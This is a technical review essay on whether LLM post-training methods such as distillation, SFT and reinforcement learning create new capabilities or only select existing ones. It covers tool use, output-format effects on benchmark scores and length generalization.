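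Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with more attempts the base model caught up with the student and then overtook it. The student never solved seven of the 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. But DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, trained on the 800,000 R1 samples, still beat the base model at 256 attempts on AIME 2025, solving 70.0% of the problems against 56.7%. Another 256 attempts did not improve the base model's score. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve only when it introduces new knowledge.

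I think this conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The two students had different teachers, and one was trained on at most 30,000 solutions while the other was trained on 800,000, including solutions to much more varied problems. The extra coverage could have come from any of these differences. The filter also doesn't keep out new knowledge. For example, a model that solves a problem by trying cases may learn from the teacher's solution that a theorem settles it.

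Tang and Yang controlled what the teacher knew. They created 25 random lookup tables, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits, and taught the student 20 of them. The student learned to apply the tables in a chain, with each step using the previous result, as in ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d. It had not seen trees such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), in which the model has to hold one result while it works out another. Tang and Yang then made one teacher that also knew the other five tables and another that could also handle trees, and used each to train the student by on-policy distillation.

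The student of the second teacher solved 79% of problems with tree structures that neither model had seen in training, averaged over four base models. A student distilled from an unchanged copy of itself solved 0.7%. The theory of process rewards would predict this, since the student needed only a reasonable chance of making the right choice at each step. As with the string functions, selection may also have contributed, because training on chains may have suppressed an ability to follow brackets that the base model already had.

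Facts transferred much less well. The first teacher's student correctly answered only 13% of questions about the five new tables. The cause is the loss, which averages over the student's probabilities (reverse KL), whereas ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's (forward KL). Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.99, while the student gives it 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly over the nine wrong digits. The gradient raising the right digit's raw score is 0.99 under forward KL but only 0.011 under reverse KL. The teacher gives all the wrong digits equally low probabilities, so reverse KL gives the student almost no indication of how to change its answer. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B.

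The 13% score makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because each question required four lookups. A student that had learned 58% of the table entries would answer only about 11% of the questions correctly. But in a test with real facts, the failure was complete. The teacher could answer 85% of a set of questions about events in 2026, but its student scored 10% after training, slightly lower than before. Ge and colleagues' gains on factual questions may therefore have come from better recall of facts that the student had already partly learned.

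### What a thousand examples can do

The strongest argument for selection is that distillation sometimes needs very little data. Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, each reported large gains in mathematical reasoning from about a thousand worked solutions. That is too few to cover competition mathematics, so most of the necessary knowledge must have been in the model already.

The results also depend on the starting model in a way that fits this explanation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports fine-tuning several base models on 800 examples from LIMO-v2, a later version of the dataset. AIME 2024 scores rose by up to 2.6 times for Qwen2.5-7B and two Qwen3 base models, while other models of similar size and initial accuracy got much worse. The paper attributes the difference to whether a base model already tended to write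 expressions of doubt such as "Wait". *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) likewise concludes that students mainly learn how to structure their reasoning, since neither correct final answers nor problem variety was the main bottleneck in its experiments.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), often cited to show that imitation is superficial, found that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its ability. Chat answers mostly show a conclusion, while solutions from newer reasoning teachers contain thousands of tokens of working, including false starts and corrections. Style also matters more than it used to. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) found that the tokens whose ranking changed most in distillation were words such as "wait" and "But". In a long solution, these words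 often introduce a check of the previous step, so copying them can improve the answer.

A large dataset may teach a model something new even if a small one only elicits a skill it already has. R1's students learned from about a thousand times as many examples as LIMO's, and DeepSeek's 1.5B model gained coverage that Kim and colleagues' student did not. The simplest explanation is that the first few hundred solutions mostly change how a model uses what it knows, while a much larger number can add to what it knows. A direct test would hold the teacher fixed and measure pass@k at a large k as the number of examples grows.

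### Students that cannot follow the teacher

If a demonstration were enough, the best teacher would always produce the best student. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 problems. They compared long, reflective solutions with short ones, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for some of the Qwen2.5 students:

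| Student size | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3B parameters did better with short solutions. The evidence on the teacher's size is weaker, since the 3B student did about equally well with a large or a small teacher. The student's size may not be the cause of its trouble with long solutions, because a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with them than a general one. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow long solutions. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, better than either kind alone.

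On-policy distillation has a similar problem. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained copies of one student with different teachers and tested them on 172 competitive programming problems. The best teacher was a version of the student that had improved through reinforcement learning. It raised the student's mean score from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100, while two stronger teachers each lowered it to below 4. This teacher also gave the student's own tokens the highest average probability. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that if the teacher's reasoning is too different from the student's, the teacher's scores no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

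*Solving Without Stopping* shows how this can happen. Before distillation, the 0.6B student ended its reasoning in 61% of responses, but only 4% of those responses gave a correct answer. The teacher's scores removed most of the wrong endings but did not show the student where else to stop, because in a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Late in training, the student ended its reasoning only 2% of the time. It often wrote the correct answer in the middle of a response and then kept writing.

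So a student's existing abilities do limit what it can learn from a teacher, but not in the way the selection account describes. The student has to be able to follow the solution, or to reach points where the teacher's advice is useful, but it doesn't need to have solved the problem before.

### Looking for new machinery inside the model

If distillation creates an ability, one might expect a corresponding change inside the network. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for one in the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to a model's output and kept the most important connections, which they called a circuit. A head is "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

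Distillation and SFT added many such heads, and most of those that appeared during SFT remained until the end of training. GRPO added only a few at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward. About two-thirds of the base model's heads stayed in the circuit after distillation. Park and colleagues conclude that distillation adds specialised components, while GRPO mainly makes better use of existing ones.

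The paper tests whether the new heads matter by setting the output of about five to ten of them to zero. In the 1.5B model distilled from R1, accuracy fell from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 and from 26.6% to 16.6% on AIME 2025. The paper says that removing the heads consistently harms performance, but in the 7B model accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2024 and from 43.3% to 46.6% on AIME 2025, and fell only on AMC. Even in the 1.5B model, on two of the four benchmarks, removing heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the new heads did.

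The word "emergent" can also mislead. Training does not add attention heads, so all these heads existed beforehand and may have done similar work on other text. The two circuits also came from different text, with openings such as "To determine the…" for the base model and "Okay, so I have this problem…" for the reasoning model. Some heads may have entered the circuit only because the text had changed. One could check this by running the base model on the distilled model's reasoning and seeing whether the same heads become important. Without that check, the study provides stronger evidence that distillation and GRPO change a network differently than it does that either method builds something new.

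### Where the teacher's skill came from

Distillation copies a skill from a teacher model, which must have acquired it somehow. R1's reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning. Its predecessor R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning, reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning on a 671-billion-parameter base model. Reinforcement learning may therefore have selected R1's strategies from those the very large base model already had, and smaller models then copied them.

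This defence preserves the selection account only by changing its claim. The student was not limited to what its own samples contained, so the remaining claim is that no model in the chain can do more than the first teacher's base model could already do. Testing this claim would require sampling that base model heavily. DeepSeek's researchers expect that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

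In the multi-teacher recipe, the chain is much shorter, because the specialists and the student start from the same fine-tuned model. The student can have a better combination of skills than any one specialist, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that the student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains. But each skill came from the specialists' training, so whether it was new depends on what that training did.

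Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct responses, and its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used responses from a version trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost equal to that version's own 74.8%. They infer that reinforcement learning had produced better responses than any the base model could give. Alternatively, the base model's correct responses may have been a mixture of sound methods and lucky ones, and reinforcement learning may have already removed most of the lucky ones. Fine-tuning on only the base model's soundest responses would help to decide between these explanations.

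## Tool use and new output formats

A model with a Python interpreter can solve problems that it could never work through in text. Much of this improvement may come from the tool itself rather than from an ability added by post-training, and some may come from the trained model having learned to write its answers where the scoring program reads them.

### One tool call, step by step

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can search a collection of documents and is asked, "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The models in the paper write their tool calls in plain text.

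1. The prompt describes the tool: its name, what it does and how to write a call. Here a call is a line that starts with the word "Search" and continues with a query.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a call, sampling one token at a time as usual.
3. A program outside the model detects the call, pauses the sampling and runs the search.
4. The program inserts the result into the text after the call. In this case it is a paragraph that names the film's director.
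5. The model continues from the longer text. It can now search for the director, whose name it might never have produced unaided, and then answer.

Other tools work similarly. In an example from Lin and Xu, a model reduces a geometry problem to an equation, writes a short Python program that tests the equation for 10,000 pairs of whole numbers, and gets back the answer, 940. Many models mark the start and end of a tool call with special tokens instead of ordinary words.

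### Training on calls but not on results

The finished text contains both tokens the model generated and tokens the tool returned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training with reinforcement learning, gives the usual rule, which is to train on the model's reasoning, calls and final answer, and to mask the tool results by leaving them out of the loss. The masked results stay in the context. *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains, for database queries, that the model needs the returned rows to decide what to do next but should not learn to reproduce them.

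In reinforcement learning, the mask follows from the mathematics. The probability of a rollout is the product of the model's probabilities for its own text a and the environment's probabilities for the results o:

P(rollout) = ∏ π(aₜ | text so far) × ∏ E(oₜ | text so far, aₜ).

E does not depend on the model's parameters, so it drops out of ∇ log P. Without the mask, the update would treat the results as the model's own choices. After a success it would train the model to recite search results, and after a failure it would make accurate text less probable. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) masks retrieved text for the same reason. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports that without the mask, the reward for a 3B model with several tools quickly collapsed to −1, although it notes that earlier findings with a single tool were different.

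In SFT, by contrast, masking is a choice, because predicting what a command will do is a reasonable exercise in itself. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, with and without the terminal's output in the loss. They then gave both versions the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@16 for the 8B model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

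| Loss during SFT | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own text only | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Model's text and terminal output | 22.5% | 27.0% |

Reinforcement learning slightly lowered coverage from one starting point and raised it from the other. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary SFT had left the model worse than the base model at predicting terminal output, and they think this gave it fewer useful commands to explore. The final gap is only three tasks, 24 against 21, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, whether reinforcement learning appears to narrow or widen the range of tasks a model can solve may depend on a small detail of the preceding training stage.

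### New tokens and missing skills

A new call format can hide a skill that a model already has. Suppose a model writes good search queries, but its developers require every call to begin and end with tokens they have just added to the vocabulary. If the model gives each new token a probability of one in a million, it will produce a valid call at most about once in 10¹² attempts, and no practical number of samples would reveal the skill. If the developers used an ordinary word such as "Search" as the marker, the same model might write valid calls immediately.

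SFT removes this obstacle quickly because demonstrations raise scores most for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. To reach even odds, a new token's raw score has to rise by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, relative to the others. Every demonstration contains the same two tokens and so raises their scores, and the model does not have to learn anything new about searching.

A few hundred demonstrations can greatly change how a model uses a tool. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on 200 demonstrations written in plain text, with no new tokens. Afterwards, 97.7% of the model's search-query sequences had not appeared in the starting model's samples for the same question.

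New syntax is therefore poor evidence against the selection account, even though the trained model writes strings that nobody could have sampled before training. Anthropic's persona selection model already makes an exception for it. Valid syntax is also poor evidence that a model can use tools well. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), a model trained with a variant of distillation that removed all negative feedback made 8,573 well-formed calls, but 7,531 (88%) of them named tools that were not on the list it had received.

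A model trained on a new format may still keep a rival format it already had. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaVT*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to request several clips from a long video at once. The model already had a format for single calls, but reinforcement learning alone produced no usable calls of the new kind, so they began with SFT. The fine-tuned model followed the new format almost perfectly when it always took its most likely token. Under the random sampling used in reinforcement learning, it soon went back to a different call tag, and its average format score fell to about 0.1 out of 1. When the researchers fine-tuned it on that other tag instead, it drifted towards the tag used in the first fine-tuning. SFT apparently changed the balance between the two formats without removing either, as the selection account would predict.

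An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, followed the format almost perfectly but made no tool calls during reinforcement learning, so it could not learn when they help. Yang and colleagues suggest that this was because it had a weaker tendency to call tools, but acknowledge that the two models differ in other ways. Even Qwen3-VL almost stopped calling the tool within seven training steps, because it could answer many questions from the initial frames. The researchers randomly varied the number of initial frames so that some questions needed the tool, which helped keep it in use.

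### How much of the gain is format?

A model that already has a skill can appear to gain it when it only learns the expected output format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how often this happens when models trained on mathematics take multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a box, a LaTeX command common in mathematics. On one question, a base model wrote that the correct answer was B, while the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. Over 500 science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, and 9.8 points when answers stated in the text of the same outputs also counted.

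Across four pairs of 7B models and three benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when Lyu applied the more flexible program, so 82% of the gain was due to output format. The share was 77% when language models read the responses instead, and still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. But the size of the effect depends on the models and the test. It was almost absent in a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, and in free-form mathematics, where both base and trained models boxed nearly every answer. The study therefore casts more doubt on claims that mathematical training carries over to other subjects than on the gains in mathematics itself.

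Format also matters within mathematics, at least for some models. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. This alone improved its MATH-500 score by about 29% and its average over several benchmarks by about 11%, although rewarding correct answers worked better. The prompt template can have a similar effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that a suitable template made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer a question at all. Researchers who test a base model without one may mistake its failure to answer for a lack of ability.

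Several studies nevertheless found gains that format cannot explain:

- In *WildSci* (2026), a program could extract an answer from 88.86% of responses after five training steps and from about 95% after 20, but accuracy went on rising after that.
- *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested trained models under different templates and answer formats, including one with room for only a number and no written reasoning. Gains of 5.5 to 9.7 points remained in every case.
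- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models for being confident in their answers, and this generally did better than a reward for format alone.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) offers a way to separate the two effects when nobody has tested several formats. A response scores only if its answer is both readable and correct. Assume that unreadable responses are no more likely than readable ones to contain correct reasoning. The starting model's true accuracy is then at most its score divided by its share of readable responses, while the trained model's true accuracy is at least its score. Therefore

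true gain ≥ score after − (score before ÷ share readable before).

Suppose a model's score rises from 30% to 55%, and 60% of its responses were readable before training. Its true accuracy beforehand was at most 50% (30/60), so at least 5 of the 25 points reflect real improvement. By this kind of measure, the study found a substantial real improvement in Qwen3-8B.

### What a tool adds without any training

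Lin and Xu prove that tools can expand a model's empirical support. In their random-function example, a model without the tool has to guess the m-bit output, which multiplies its probability of writing the solution by exactly 2^−m. If m is large enough, a threshold can be set between the probabilities with and without the tool, so that only the model with the tool has the solution in its empirical support. They also show that the model loses nothing by having the tool, because it can still write anything it could write without the tool by never making a call.

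The theorem on support preservation does not apply to the returned bits because they enter the text without being sampled. The proof is less convincing on whether the tool can also make some solutions less likely. A model that often calls the tool has less probability left for solutions written entirely in text, and some of these could fall below the threshold.

A second theorem shows that for any limit on output length, there is a problem size at which a program fits within the limit but its steps written out in full do not. For example, a loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, while writing out every check would take more than ten million tokens. The theorem applies only when a model without the tool carries out the same algorithm step by step. Such a model may instead find a formula that makes the loop unnecessary, which Lin and Xu would count as a different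 strategy.

They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B without one. The olympiad problems are 512 of the hardest in Omni-MATH:

| Benchmark | pass@1, without tool → with tool | pass@256, without tool → with tool |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% → 78.3% | 90.0% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% → 68.4% | 86.7% → 96.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 35.9% → 51.3% | 68.4% → 82.0% |

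The two models' curves never crossed. With 256 attempts at each olympiad problem, 15.4% of all the problems were solved only by the model with the interpreter, and 1.8% only by the other model. The model with the interpreter led by about 9 points even on the problems that seemed least suited to computation.

These results are weak evidence against the selection account because the comparison changes both the training and the tool. The proof assumes the same language model with and without the interpreter, so the expansion it describes happens once the interpreter is connected, before any training. This is compatible with selection, since the original model could presumably already write Python and the interpreter adds the ability to run it. The fair control is the original Qwen3-8B with the same interpreter, a suitable prompt and the same limits. Only a gap that remained in that comparison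 would be due to post-training.

Lin and Xu also report that changing how a model uses a tool does not always improve its results. They modified the training so that the model first called the tool after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and made 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 hardly changed.

### Giving both models the same tool

Zhai and colleagues ran the fair comparison with a search tool. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to T tool uses. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the search tool described in its prompt. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset, and another with SFT on one demonstration for each of the same questions.

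The tests included 100 comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and 100 bridge questions, where the second search depends on the result of the first, as in the Film X example. There were also 100 mathematics problems without the tool. The table shows how many each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where the tool was available:

| | Starting model | After GRPO | After SFT |
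|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |

On bridge questions, GRPO gained five problems and lost one, while SFT gained three and lost seven. The GRPO model was slightly worse than the starting model with a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), matched it at about four attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where the RL-trained model was ahead with few attempts and the starting model was ahead with many. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

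Five against one is weak evidence, however. If the starting model and the GRPO model were equally capable, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would be

2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64, or about 22%.

Between GRPO and SFT the split was 9 to 1, for which the probability is

2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 22/1,024, or about 2%.

By this measure, the evidence that GRPO left the model with a wider reach than SFT did is therefore about ten times stronger than the evidence that GRPO extended the starting model's reach. It is uncertain whether SFT reduced that reach, since a split at least as uneven as 3 to 7 would occur by chance about 34% of the time.

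Comparison questions also split 5 to 1 in favour of GRPO. If the two models were equally good, a combined split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. But the starting model solved 84 comparison questions with one search allowed, two more than with five, so letting each model use its best search limit would shrink GRPO's lead on those questions. GRPO's score on bridge questions also rose from 78 to 81 over the last 150 training steps, so the choice of checkpoint can change the score by nearly as much as the whole gain over the starting model.

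The tests without searching suggest that format played a part on comparison questions. These often ask which of two things is older or larger, so a model that guessed would often be right. Yet without searching, the starting model solved only 6% of them in 64 attempts, compared with 24% after GRPO and 67% after SFT. Training probably made the models more likely to give a short answer that the exact-match checker would accept. This is less likely to explain the five bridge questions that GRPO gained. The starting model found the right first paragraph for each of them, but then took the wrong name from it, repeated its first question or wrote a poor second query. The GRPO model more often copied the right name directly into its next search.

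SFT may have done badly because its demonstrations were too similar. The researchers built all 200 by filling in a template with the dataset's annotations, so the model saw the same stock phrases each time. After SFT it tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches per bridge question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after GRPO, which used the same questions but trained the model on its own varied attempts. Demonstrations from a capable agent might have closed the gap.

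Zhai and colleagues explain GRPO's gains as something close to selection. They measured how predictable the GRPO model's successful attempts were to the starting model, and found fairly low perplexities of 2.07 for its search queries and 3.08 for its reasoning. They conclude that GRPO shifted probability towards existing strategies that more often led to correct answers, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set".

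This is compatible with an expansion of empirical support. As in the 30-step example, making a common step more reliable can let the model find a complete solution within 64 attempts. But the paper formally defines expansion as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. No experiment with 64 attempts could show that, and softmax models never meet the definition.

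### Tools that were absent from training

If post-training taught a model only particular call strings, it would help little with new tools. Two studies from 2026 tested this by giving models descriptions of tools that had not appeared in training.

*ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and kept some of the apps out of training. After ordinary GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B completed 70.83% of the tasks that needed only familiar tools and 61.15% of the 417 tasks that needed at least one new tool. The paper's own method raised these figures to 78.17% and 70.02% by adding a loss that gives calls with the same function similar internal representations, so that searching for a song in one app resembles searching for a product in another. With the 4B model, the method cut unproductive trial calls from 12.75 to 4.07 per task. GPT-5.5, which had the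 same tool descriptions but no training on these tasks, completed 63.07% of the tasks with new tools.

The held-out tools mostly did familiar things under new names, so the models had to apply functions they already knew more than learn new ones. The main comparisons show that Fang and colleagues' training transfers better than ordinary GRPO. But they leave out the untrained Qwen3.5 models, so they don't show how much either method improved the starting models' ability to use unfamiliar tools.

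Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, do report the starting models' scores. They taught models to make some test calls before attempting a task, using SFT on a stronger model's solutions to 1,500 queries and then GRPO on 800 more. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks outside the training data, TMDB (queries to a film database) and ToolHop (questions that need a chain of tools):

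| Starting model | TMDB, before → after | ToolHop, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% → 86% | 16.68% → 37.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% → 82% | 38.59% → 45.03% |

Ordinary distillation from the same teacher, without the test calls, lowered both models' scores on TMDB to 65% and 70%. So practice with tools does not transfer automatically, and the habit of testing a tool before relying on it seems to have helped.

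Selection could still explain these gains if the untrained models could already test an unfamiliar tool but seldom did. The smaller gains for Qwen3-8B, which was already better with tools, fit that explanation. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy at a low sampling temperature, not coverage over many attempts, so their results do not show whether it is correct. A direct test would be to prompt the untrained Qwen2.5 model to try each tool first, sample it several hundred times per question, and check whether the trained model still solves questions that the untrained model never does.

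## Solving problems longer than those trained on

Researchers use the term "length generalization" for at least three things. The input can be longer than any in training, as when a model trained to add 16-digit numbers is given 100-digit ones. The model can reason for more tokens than its training allowed. Or the task can require a longer chain of steps, each using the result of the last, as when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls. A model may succeed at one of these and fail at another.

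All three raise the question of whether training taught the model something about long problems or only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. The same question came up with the deeply nested string functions and the longer modular-arithmetic problems.

### How small gains per step add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

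n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an increase in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny but makes the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time ten times longer. The evaluator METR uses the same 50% threshold for its time horizons, which measure task length by how long the work takes humans.

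The formula also gives the starting model's chance of success on longer tasks. If training multiplies the task length that the model completes half the time by r, the starting model completes a task of the new length with probability 0.5^r. For a tenfold increase, that is one in 1,024, so 1,024 attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. For a thirtyfold increase, it is about one in a billion, which is too rare to find by sampling, as in the 30-step example. A starting model's complete failure on very long problems is therefore weak evidence that training added anything except reliability.

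### Errors that lead to more errors

Real models do not have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt contained all the necessary knowledge, and the task required no planning. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would complete about 69 turns without a mistake in half of its runs.

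To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, apparently because the text was longer. The largest models mostly avoided this drop. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly drifts towards a "personality that makes errors". This fits the persona form of the selection account quite well, since the record of mistakes shifts the model into a worse mode.

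Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, showed no self-conditioning even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. But these models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and deleting the history helped non-thinking models too, so part of the improvement may come from not using those answers.

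Written reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in one response. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about 99.99% reliability per step. Addition is an easy test of this ability, though, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of one after another.

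Later work supports using the formula only as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model and reports that long runs tend to either go well or derail completely. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that extra blocks of text disrupt a counter that the model updates at every step far more than they disrupt its work on the current item. "Reliability per step" therefore covers several skills that can fail separately. Supporting the weaker skills can help a model complete long tasks. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls, with repeated sampling to make the arithmetic reliable.

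### Practising longer chains

If keeping track of a long task is a separate skill, practice on single steps may not improve it. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* by linking grade-school problems from GSM8K so that each answer became a number in the next problem. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of linked pairs. It would have solved 68.5% of the pairs if its errors had been independent.

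The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on single problems, then on pairs, and so on up to chains of five, rewarding only the final answer. Chains of six or more never appeared in training.

| Problems in the chain | Starting model | After training on single problems | After training on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
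| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Practice on single problems hardly helped with chains, as in the string-function experiment. Motwani and colleagues explain this with an extra factor for each step, which represents skills such as keeping track of intermediate values. For the second step, the table implies that this factor rose from 0.51 to 0.79, while accuracy on single problems barely changed. Some of the initial shortfall may simply be because linking puts strange numbers into the problems, such as a letter's page count taken from the answer to a question about money. This may make each problem harder than it was alone.

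The trained model kept its lead on chains of six to eight problems with 128 attempts per chain, and Motwani and colleagues conclude that it learned new capabilities. A modest gain on each problem in the chain could explain the same result. As chains grew from one problem to five, each added problem cut the starting model's accuracy to about 46% of its previous value on average, and the trained model's to about 58%. Extending these rates to chains of eight gives 0.3% and 1.9%, close to the measured 0.0% and 2.2%. If all chains of eight were equally hard, a model with a success rate of 0.3% would solve about a third of them in 128 attempts and nearly all of them in about 1,000. More sampling might therefore close the gap seen at 128 attempts.

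The order of training mattered. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the next stage more successes to learn from. A run that used similar compute but trained only on chains of five left accuracy on those chains at 1.5%, lower than before the run.

A curriculum of this kind stops working if the model almost never solves problems of the next length. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model that had learned tasks of depth one and two from demonstrations succeeded at most once per 2,048 rollouts at depth three. After 150 steps of GRPO on depth-three tasks, pass@64 had risen only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Partial credit did not help either, but 250 demonstrations at depth three raised pass@64 to 9.2%.

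### Self-training on slightly longer inputs

A model can extend its reach even without rewards. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a transformer with only 14 million parameters on correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first so that the model could carry as it wrote. They then repeated three steps:

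1. The model answers 50,000 problems that are one digit longer than any so far.
2. It trains on its own answers, mixed with the earlier data. Nobody checks the answers.
3. The next round adds another digit.

The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The method works because the model is nearly always right on sums only one digit longer than those it was trained on, so it mostly learns from correct answers.

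On harder tasks, wrong answers in one round made the next round worse, until performance collapsed in what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. They prevented this with two filters that do not require knowing the right answer. Wrong answers were often too short, because the model had dropped digits or whole steps, so one filter discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. For the other, they trained several models from different random seeds and kept only the answers that most of them agreed on. When five models multiplied five-digit by six-digit numbers, they were right 31% of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of them were right 93.3% of the time.

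| Task | Longest correct examples supplied | Length reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 to 75 digits | Answer length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Both |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement |

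With each round, the model could also handle addition and copying inputs that exceeded the longest it had trained on by a larger margin. Pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters progressed to longer inputs faster than the small transformer did.

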